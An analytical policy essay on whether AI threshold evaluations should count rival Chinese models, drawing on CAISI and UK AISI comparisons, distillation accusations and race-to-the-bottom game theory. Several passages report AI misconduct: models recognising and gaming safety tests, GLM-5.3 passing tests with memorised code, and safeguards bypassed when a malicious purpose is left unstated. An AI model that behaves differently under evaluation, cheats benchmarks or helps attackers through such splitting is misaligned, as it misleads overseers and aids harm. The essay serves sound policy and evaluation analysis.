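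Some of these advocates profit from the policies that the argument supports. Transformer notes that some are seeking government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns, while others sincerely believe what they say. Supporters of a slowdown face the same suspicion. In Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, the investor Michael Burry calls the companies' appeals for a slowdown self-serving, because slower development would protect established firms from new competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China. Because motives on both sides are mixed, the argument has to be judged by how much harm a halt would do.

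### A cost of stopping, not a measure of danger

The harm a halt would do doesn't change how dangerous the American model is, and Sacks himself treats the two questions separately. He opposes a general pause, yet he told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." The day before that interview, he wrote to the AI companies, "I support your decision to be responsible", on the condition that their unreleased models were scary enough to justify slowing down. He was accusing the companies of seeking favourable regulation, so he wasn't endorsing their campaign, but his remarks show that someone can believe firmly in the race and still think a developer should judge its own model by how dangerous it is.

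Clayton's version is harder to set aside because he describes falling behind as a risk, so one could reply to the point above that an evaluator who reports on risk should include this one. But the risk Clayton describes comes from what adversaries would do with their own models during an American halt. It belongs in a comparison between releasing the model and holding it back, which officials can make properly only if the risk estimate for release is sound.

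Suppose an evaluator estimates the expected harm from releasing a model at 10 units, and officials estimate the expected harm from holding it back at 8. They should hold it back. Now suppose the evaluator, worried about China, lowers the first figure to 7. The officials compare 7 with 8 and allow the release. China's progress is then counted twice, once in the evaluator's figure and once in the officials' own, and the officials can't correct the mistake because they don't know the evaluator lowered the figure.

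### The length of the halt and the size of the lead

As an argument about what a halt would lose, the strategic case depends on how long the halt lasts and how large the American lead is. If the rival keeps a steady pace and the American developer later resumes at its old one, each month of halt takes about a month off the lead. In June 2026, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios. On his figure, a one-month halt for further testing would leave the United States five to eight months ahead, whereas a one-year halt would leave it three to six months behind. Others think the lead is much smaller. A contributor to The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months in *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, in which case even a one-month halt would use up a third to a half of it.

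The advocates also disagree about the size of the US lead. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot", in remarks reported in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), while the article under Townsend's and Dunford's names calls the margin razor-thin. Either belief could be a reason to value the lead, since a large lead is worth having and a small one is easy to lose. But if Trump is right, halting for a few weeks of extra safety work on one model would put the lead at much less risk than if Townsend and Dunford are right.

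A threshold finding also rarely calls for the pause of "all development" that Sacks warned about. It concerns one model, and the usual response is to add safeguards or restrict access. The developer and other American companies may continue their research in the meantime. If one company holds back its best model, the nation's lead falls only to that of the next-best American model, which may be almost as good. The loss would be much larger if all the leading companies crossed the same threshold around the same time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related distinction when he backed Amodei's call. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable, though he accepted that safety work would make development slower than it could be.

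The value of a few months' lead is also disputed. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, such a lead is "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. The outlet's opinion article adds that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage", and that countries gain more from spreading the technology through their economies than from building the best model first. It says Chinese open-source models are becoming the default platform for national AI projects across the Global South. If so, influence over standards may depend more on whose models are cheap and available than on who is first.

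These objections are persuasive for weapons that take years to buy and learn to use, but less so for cyber defence. A security team can use a new model on the day it gets access, and a few months may be long enough to fix many flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The emphasis on spreading the technology can also support the opposite conclusion, because if use matters more than invention, restricting a model's release could harm the country more than delaying the training of the next one.

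Finally, the argument depends on China continuing while the United States stops. Sacks thinks China is unlikely to halt, and no one has shown that it would. But whether it would depends partly on American policy. Amodei asked for coordinated safety standards among democracies and for negotiations with China. If both countries halted, neither would lose ground to the other. Trump has said that he would rather not cooperate on the technology because the United States is ahead. His choice makes it more likely that any American halt would be unilateral, and so would set the United States back relative to China.

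### Using both arguments for the same model

The two arguments also depend on conflicting assumptions. Substitution requires the rival's model to be about as capable as the American one, while the strategic argument, at least as Trump puts it, requires the United States to be well ahead. If the United States is well ahead, attackers have no equal substitute for its newest model, and restricting that model could prevent a good deal of harm. Substitution becomes more plausible if China has drawn level, but then the United States has no lead to lose by halting, though it could still fall behind.

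An official could consistently hold both positions by applying them to different capabilities. A Chinese open-weight model might match the American one at finding software flaws but lag well behind it in scientific research. The substitution argument would then apply to a cyber threshold, while the lead worth protecting would be in scientific research.

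## How well an evaluator can know a rival's models

An official who says that a Chinese model matches an American one at finding software flaws is making a claim about both models. US evaluators can usually test the American model with its developer's help. If a threshold finding takes the Chinese model into account, they must assess that model too, and the finding can be no more reliable than that assessment.

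The second finding has to show that the rival's model can do the harmful task about as well as the domestic one. It also has to show how much the rival model's safeguards would hinder an attacker, and whether the attacker could get the model and run it. If the rival has not released the model, the evaluator must first establish that it exists.

### Measurements of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored higher than the DeepSeek models on almost every benchmark, and its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% against 91.8%) but far below it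 on Cybench, a cyber benchmark (40% against 73.5%).

CAISI (2026) then evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method, adapted from educational testing, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between them into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together from the models' results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so its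 odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for the next leading Chinese model. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed similarly to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cyber. But models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. These scores matter more to the substitution argument than the gap in months, because an attacker who cannot use Mythos Preview needs a substitute that is about as good now.

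UK AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as a model released five months before it. The institute also ran each model ten times on the 32-step simulated network attack, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this test than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it came out. DeepSeek's gap on this test was therefore probably longer than seven months. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

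Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The American average was 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

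Results vary more for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST estimated a gap of around four months, and that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. But the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the comparison with Astra is rough. Even so, GLM-5.3 could be nearly level with Mythos and well behind Astra, which is a newer model.

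| Chinese model | Evaluator | Tests | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, as reported by The Straits Times | Cyber | 4 months |

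The most reassuring result in the table is that two governments' institutes both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, even though they used largely different cyber tasks.

### Safeguards and access

A Chinese model's safeguards can look strong or weak depending on the request. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that it could not finish SaferAI's cyber test. An official who quoted only CAISI's first test could describe GLM-5.2 as well guarded, even though an attacker could have gotten its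 help by leaving out the malicious purpose.

GLM-5.3 does not seem much better protected. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so independent replication would help. The exact rate matters less because users can remove the model's safeguards. CAISI describes its own results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easy that model is to misuse.

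Safeguards also complicate the comparison on the American side. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Those versions suit a threshold about what a model could do without safeguards, but an ordinary attacker cannot get them. To learn what an attacker would lose by switching to a Chinese model, an evaluator would have to compare that model as the attacker could run it with the American model as its developer proposes to release it. On that comparison, a less capable Chinese model might be more useful to the attacker.

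Access is easier to establish for open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and ran it on rented data-centre chips, which a well-funded attacker could also do. UK AISI estimated that one full run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus. Tests that give every model the same number of attempts don't capture this advantage, though more attempts may not help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

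People have already switched to Chinese models for defensive work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Why the figures disagree

Developers can choose the benchmarks that they publish. DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 were similarly flattering. On 35 benchmarks that the company published, its model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to the pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models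 Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Companies can also inflate their scores by preparing for public benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that scores on well-known rankings directly affect Z.ai's share price, and that many companies across the AI industry buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. An evaluator should therefore not assume that only Chinese scores are inflated.

CAISI therefore included tests that developers could not easily have trained on. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap may be larger on PortBench because it is better at separating strong models from weaker ones, rather than because DeepSeek trained for the public test. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on both benchmarks,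 with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench.

Irregular found more direct evidence of a problem with tests built on public code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. The model's success rate on such tests may therefore overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software. To compare it fairly with American models, an evaluator would have to check their runs in the same way.

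Results also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, such as writing better instructions or giving it suitable tools. UK AISI did no special elicitation on the Chinese models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI got mathematics scores 5% to 10% lower for GLM-5.2 when it left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Differences in set-up may also explain why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. A difference of a few points could decide a finding when a model is close to a threshold.

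Private companies' results can differ from the institutes' by much more. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models in security work. CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Security work covers many tasks, and a model may match its rivals at the ones a company needs but be much worse at building exploits.

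The gap also differs by domain. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within four percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but 39 points behind on its cyber test, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of samples. If a threshold concerns cyberattacks, the evaluator needs the cyber result, because the overall eight-month figure averages both domains and could overstate or understate the cyber gap.

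### Whether the gap is widening

CAISI wrote in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months". It did not say that the gap was widening, though some press coverage took the evaluation as a sign of that. CAISI's later match for GLM-5.2 implies a gap of about six months, which if anything suggests narrowing. UK AISI also found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, it gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

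By the autumn the reports seemed to contradict each other. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months, partly because Chinese companies were losing access to advanced chips.

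Both figures could be right, since they measure different things. The 3% is the difference between DeepSeek's 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench. It doesn't measure how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up or how much more dangerous Anthropic's model is. The nine months is partly a forecast. New American models had also come out in the meantime, and any gap between released models can jump the day a company releases a new one.

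The Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis cannot settle the question either. Tom's Hardware puts the leading Chinese model in November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the older GLM-5.3 a score of 60 on the same index, level with the original Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis changed its method between the older and newer scores, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that Chinese models had become much worse.

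### What outsiders cannot test

Chinese developers don't publish much of what an evaluator would want to know about their models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and chips, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on the kinds of cyber, agent security or safeguard benchmarks that CAISI used. It disclosed more about GLM-5.3, including two cyber scores, and held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model.

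With an open-weight model, an evaluator can fill these gaps by running its own tests. A closed model is harder to assess because outsiders cannot switch off its safeguards to see what it could do without them. Limited access also affected the assessment of Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI published before the planned release of the model's weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on one benchmark, whereas estimates for other models drew on a wider range of tasks.

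Even full access doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because models can recognise when they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may behave differently than they would in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, noted while working through one scenario that the scenario was probably fictional. If two models recognise tests at different rates, an evaluator could mistake that difference for a difference in safety. The same risk applies when comparing a 2025 Chinese model with a 2026 one.

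No outside evaluator can test a military model or one that a company keeps in its laboratory. Governments may learn about such systems from intelligence, but a report that a model exists, or even that it performed well in a demonstration, is not a test result. Axios called China's progress towards frontier models "one of the biggest unknowns in AI security". The published gaps are between models that companies have chosen to release or share, so they don't show how far ahead an American laboratory's unreleased models are or how far a Chinese laboratory has got in private.

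### Political reasons to overstate or understate a rival

An official who wants an American company to release its model has a reason to overstate Chinese progress. A stronger Chinese model would reduce the American model's marginal risk, and a narrow lead would make any delay seem harder to justify. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks making the second point. He estimated the lead at six to nine months and argued that "every month counts". His estimate is close to several of the measurements, so it need not be an exaggeration. But an official who relies on this argument would not welcome an evaluation that found a gap of 14 months.

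Officials can also gain by making the rival look weak. When CAISI published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and credited the president's policy for the evaluation. The results did put the United States ahead, but the gap varied widely by test. CAISI's later table shows the best of those DeepSeek models 33.5 percentage points behind GPT-5 on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and less than one point behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

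These statements show why people who benefit from a particular gap should not choose the tests or decide which results to publish, though neither shows that anyone changed a measurement. Committing to benchmarks in advance, as CAISI does, offers some protection, and so does testing by a second country's institute. The same precautions would help with companies. Z.ai benefits from appearing as capable as American laboratories, and Anthropic, which restricts its own strongest cyber model, has an interest in showing that a less guarded Chinese model is dangerous.

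### Comparisons that can support a finding

An evaluator can now make well-supported statements about a released open-weight model using tests also run on American models. In July 2026, for example, an evaluator could have reported that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits and that its safeguards did not prevent it from helping. Other laboratories could download the weights and check. The statement would need a date, because GLM-5.3 was much closer to Mythos only weeks later.

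That still falls short of what a threshold based on uplift requires. In the invented example, the evaluator knew that 28% of novices succeeded with the rival's model. CAISI and UK AISI measured what the models could do by themselves, not how much they helped novices. There is even less evidence about biological weapons. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. UK AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing inferences about others. So these tests would not have supported an official who said in July that GLM-5.2 already gave novices as much help with a pathogen as an American model did.

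Claims that China will soon have a model are even weaker evidence, including those that turn out to be right. In June, Jie Tang predicted that China would match Mythos before the end of the year, and by September Anthropic's results had partly confirmed this, at least for some cyber tasks. Tang helped found the company that built GLM-5.3, so he may have known more than he could say publicly. But an evaluator in June had only his word for it, and the first major Chinese release after his prediction, Kimi K3, produced no full exploits in 41 tasks.

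The forecast can also depend on the decision the evaluator's finding is meant to inform. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely, for instance by learning from American models' outputs. If that is roughly right, holding back an American model could delay its Chinese equivalent. An evaluator who included the expected Chinese model in the baseline would then be assuming that the American release, or something like it, had already happened.

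## How race considerations can stop any threshold from being crossed

Even if evaluators could measure every Chinese model perfectly, a rule that counts rivals' progress could mean that no release ever crosses the threshold. This could happen in several ways, most of which don't require bad faith.

### The least careful developer sets the standard

Williams and colleagues warn that if companies judge their safeguards against their competitors', the least responsible competitor sets the baseline for the whole industry. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and 8% of novices complete a hazardous task with safeguards on, compared with 31% with them off. If one developer drops its safeguards, each of the other four can point out that dropping its own would add little risk because novices can already use the unprotected model, and all five models could end up unprotected.

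Williams and colleagues think such a race to the bottom is possible unless a government or regulator can intervene. An American regulator could intervene against an American company but not against a developer in Beijing. Users can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the least careful rival may in effect have none. If American developers only had to match the safeguards on an equally capable Chinese open-weight model, they might not need any.

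### A rival is always about to catch up

Some policies take into account models that a rival does not have yet. Anthropic's 2025 competitor clause, for example, covered a developer "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.

Most published measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. At almost any time, then, an official could honestly and perhaps correctly predict that China will match the newest American model within a year. If that prediction were enough to count the future Chinese model, hardly any American model would ever cross a threshold, because evaluators would subtract the expected Chinese equivalent on the day the American model came out.

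Even if the official correctly predicts when a rival will match the American model, attackers could use that model for months before then. They would have no equal substitute during that time, and defenders would still be fixing the flaws the model can find. If the prediction is wrong, nobody will know until long after the release, and the official can always move the predicted date back.

The race for the atomic bomb shows how much can depend on predicting a rival's progress. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue that the United States put development ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

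### Small increases add up

Suppose that 5% of novices complete a hazardous task without AI, and that the threshold is a success rate 10 percentage points above the rate with the best existing model from any country. Countries A and B take turns releasing models, each 8 points better than the last.

| Release | Country | Novices who succeed | Gain over the best existing model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
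| 1 | A | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| 2 | B | 21% | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3 | A | 29% | 8 points | 24 points |
| 4 | B | 37% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 5 | A | 45% | 8 points | 40 points |

No release raises novices' success rate by 10 points over the one before, so neither country's evaluators ever find that a model has crossed the threshold. Yet novices are nine times as likely to succeed at the end as at the start. If the releases continued in the same way, the eleventh would bring the success rate to 93%, and evaluators would still not have found that any model crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this "risk creep", which Williams and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

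With a fixed baseline, such as the 5% success rate without AI, a threshold set 10 points higher stays at 15%. The first model falls short of it at 13%, but the second crosses it at 21%.

Counting the other country's models makes the accumulation harder to see. Each country's new model is 16 points better than its own previous one. If A's evaluators had compared A's models only with A's earlier ones, they would have made a finding at releases 3 and 5. B's release in between splits each 16-point step into two steps of 8. But a single country could also keep each step small by releasing smaller improvements more often, so ignoring rivals is not enough if the baseline still moves.

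The fixed baseline has a drawback too. Every release after the first crosses the threshold, so the finding alone no longer distinguishes a model that brings novices to 21% from one that brings them to 45%. Evaluators could set higher thresholds as well, for example at 20 and 30 points above the same baseline. The third release would cross the 20-point threshold, and the fourth would cross the 30-point threshold.

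### Uncertain evidence and the convenient reading

Suppose that 31% of novices succeed with a domestic model, and testers estimate that between 18% and 24% succeed with the rival's. The domestic model's uplift over the rival's is then between 7 and 13 points. If the threshold is 10 points, an evaluator who uses the high estimate for the rival will report that the domestic model has not crossed it, while one who uses the low estimate will report that it has.

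Williams and colleagues say that a company could easily overestimate a competitor's capabilities or underestimate the competitor's safeguards. Either mistake would give the company a reason to lower its own safeguards. They add that companies may think too highly of their own safety measures, and that competitive pressure could make all of these biases worse.

National security officials may also lean towards high estimates of rivals, though for a more respectable reason. Assuming that an adversary is strong can be prudent when planning a defence. But in a finding that counts rivals' progress, the same assumption is incautious, because it makes the domestic model look less dangerous.

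Governments have made large errors of this kind before. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rapidly built up its own missile force. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

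### Each country cites the other

In the alternating example, A's evaluators can justify release 3 by citing B's release 2, and B's evaluators can justify release 4 by citing A's release 3. Each group is right about the other country's model, but neither counts what its own country's releases contributed.

American and Chinese officials already describe each other's models as a threat. In September 2026 the head of China's state security ministry, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. He was warning about the danger, not arguing for looser Chinese rules, but China's leaders also want faster AI development and technological self-reliance.

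The circle is tighter if one country's models help to build the other's. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory names six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024, often through intermediaries that hide where the requests come from. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

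Some of the distilled models were very recent. By mid-2026, according to the advisory, Z.ai had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports an allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies also said distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the performance gap.

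If some of the Opus 4.8 data went into GLM-5.2, an official in the opening case who cited GLM-5.2 as a reason to release a newer American model would partly be citing an older American model.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day. According to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, published by the state-run Global Times, the ministry called the claim groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and said American companies had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The two governments disagree about whether the practice is theft, but the circularity exists either way. By the ministry's account, developers commonly distill one another's models, and if American companies also distill Chinese ones, the influence runs both ways.

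How much distillation has helped is less certain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the allegations are still contested. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report page from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. But it describes these figures as the provider's allegations, not independently verified counts, and says benchmark data can't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own engineering. Distillation may also have limits. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, the model still fell well short of the best American models at building exploits.

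The American government's position also contains some tension. In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the models only appear to match, they are worse substitutes than their scores suggest, but if they do match because they learned from American models, the American releases helped create the substitutes.

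In that second case, an evaluator should add the harm from the stronger Chinese model to the risk of the American release that would make it possible. A rival-counting rule instead subtracts the Chinese model's risk from that of the next American model. How much a release would strengthen the Chinese model depends on how the American developer releases its own, since distillation needs a large volume of outputs. A model that only vetted users can reach should be harder to distil than one that anyone can query through a chain of resold accounts.

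### What the race models assume

Researchers have used game theory to study what happens when competitors can get ahead by neglecting safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is:

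score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

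If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses its safety according to its lead over the second team:

safety of the leader = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With *e* at 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking almost no precautions. A team that leads by a full point can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

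The next table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, using two sets of sample values in the paper's formulas. When μ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety.

| Sample values | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, learning the rival's capability doubles the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever they are close, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception, shown in the second row, where public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters less.

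Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up, with two states in place of the teams, but they change how a state wins. For Armstrong and colleagues the higher score always wins. In the newer model it only makes winning more likely:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 98% chance if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

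This assumption largely accounts for the different conclusions. In a highly decisive race between close rivals, a small cut in safety can determine who wins, so knowing that the rival is close is dangerous. If luck matters more, the same cut does little to improve a state's chances. States that learn they are far apart also compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In one example with high enmity, which of the two is riskier changes at *m* = 6.

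The paper illustrates this with historical cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States prioritized its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. Most countries without nuclear weapons, by contrast, know they are far behind and don't join the race. These cases don't test the model, and Sputnik is clearer evidence that the United States hurried than that it neglected safety.

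It is hard to say which version fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive language models seem to fit that description, and a gap of a few months makes the two countries look close. That would put them in the more dangerous region of both race models. But the United States and China both keep releasing AI models rather than racing to a single launch, and either country's models could cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues also counted the loser's safety, states took even less care, because each then got only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

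*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents another model, in which the lagging state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, as long as the competitors are only moderately adversarial. If that holds for AI, a release that helps the laggard catch up through distillation could also lead it to take the risk sooner.

A rival-blind finding would not necessarily make a race safe. The models concern what competitors know when they choose how much risk to take, and American officials would still know how close China was even if their evaluators left that out. But a blind finding would give officials an undistorted estimate of the danger when they had the strongest reason to accept too much of it.

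### Conditions on counting a rival

Supporters of competitor clauses can reply that a well-written clause prevents most of these problems. OpenAI's 2025 clause, for instance, allowed weaker safeguards only if the company confirmed a competitor's position, announced the change and kept its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Requiring confirmation would help a good deal. It would rule out models that a rival is only about to have, and make it harder to defend reading weak evidence in whichever way is convenient. Evaluators can meet the requirement for open-weight models, though much less easily for closed ones. But confirmation wouldn't stop small increases from adding up, as they did in the alternating example, where every rival model existed and performed exactly as the evaluators said.

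Public notice would let outsiders follow the changes and add them up, which is useful if someone has the power to act on the total. But once a developer announces that it has lowered its safeguards, others with similar clauses could cite the announcement when they lower theirs.

The requirement to stay stricter than the rival works well if every developer accepts it, since none could then be less strict than the others, but it works badly if one doesn't. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of Anthropic's simulated attempts, so an American developer whose safeguards failed half the time would still be stricter.

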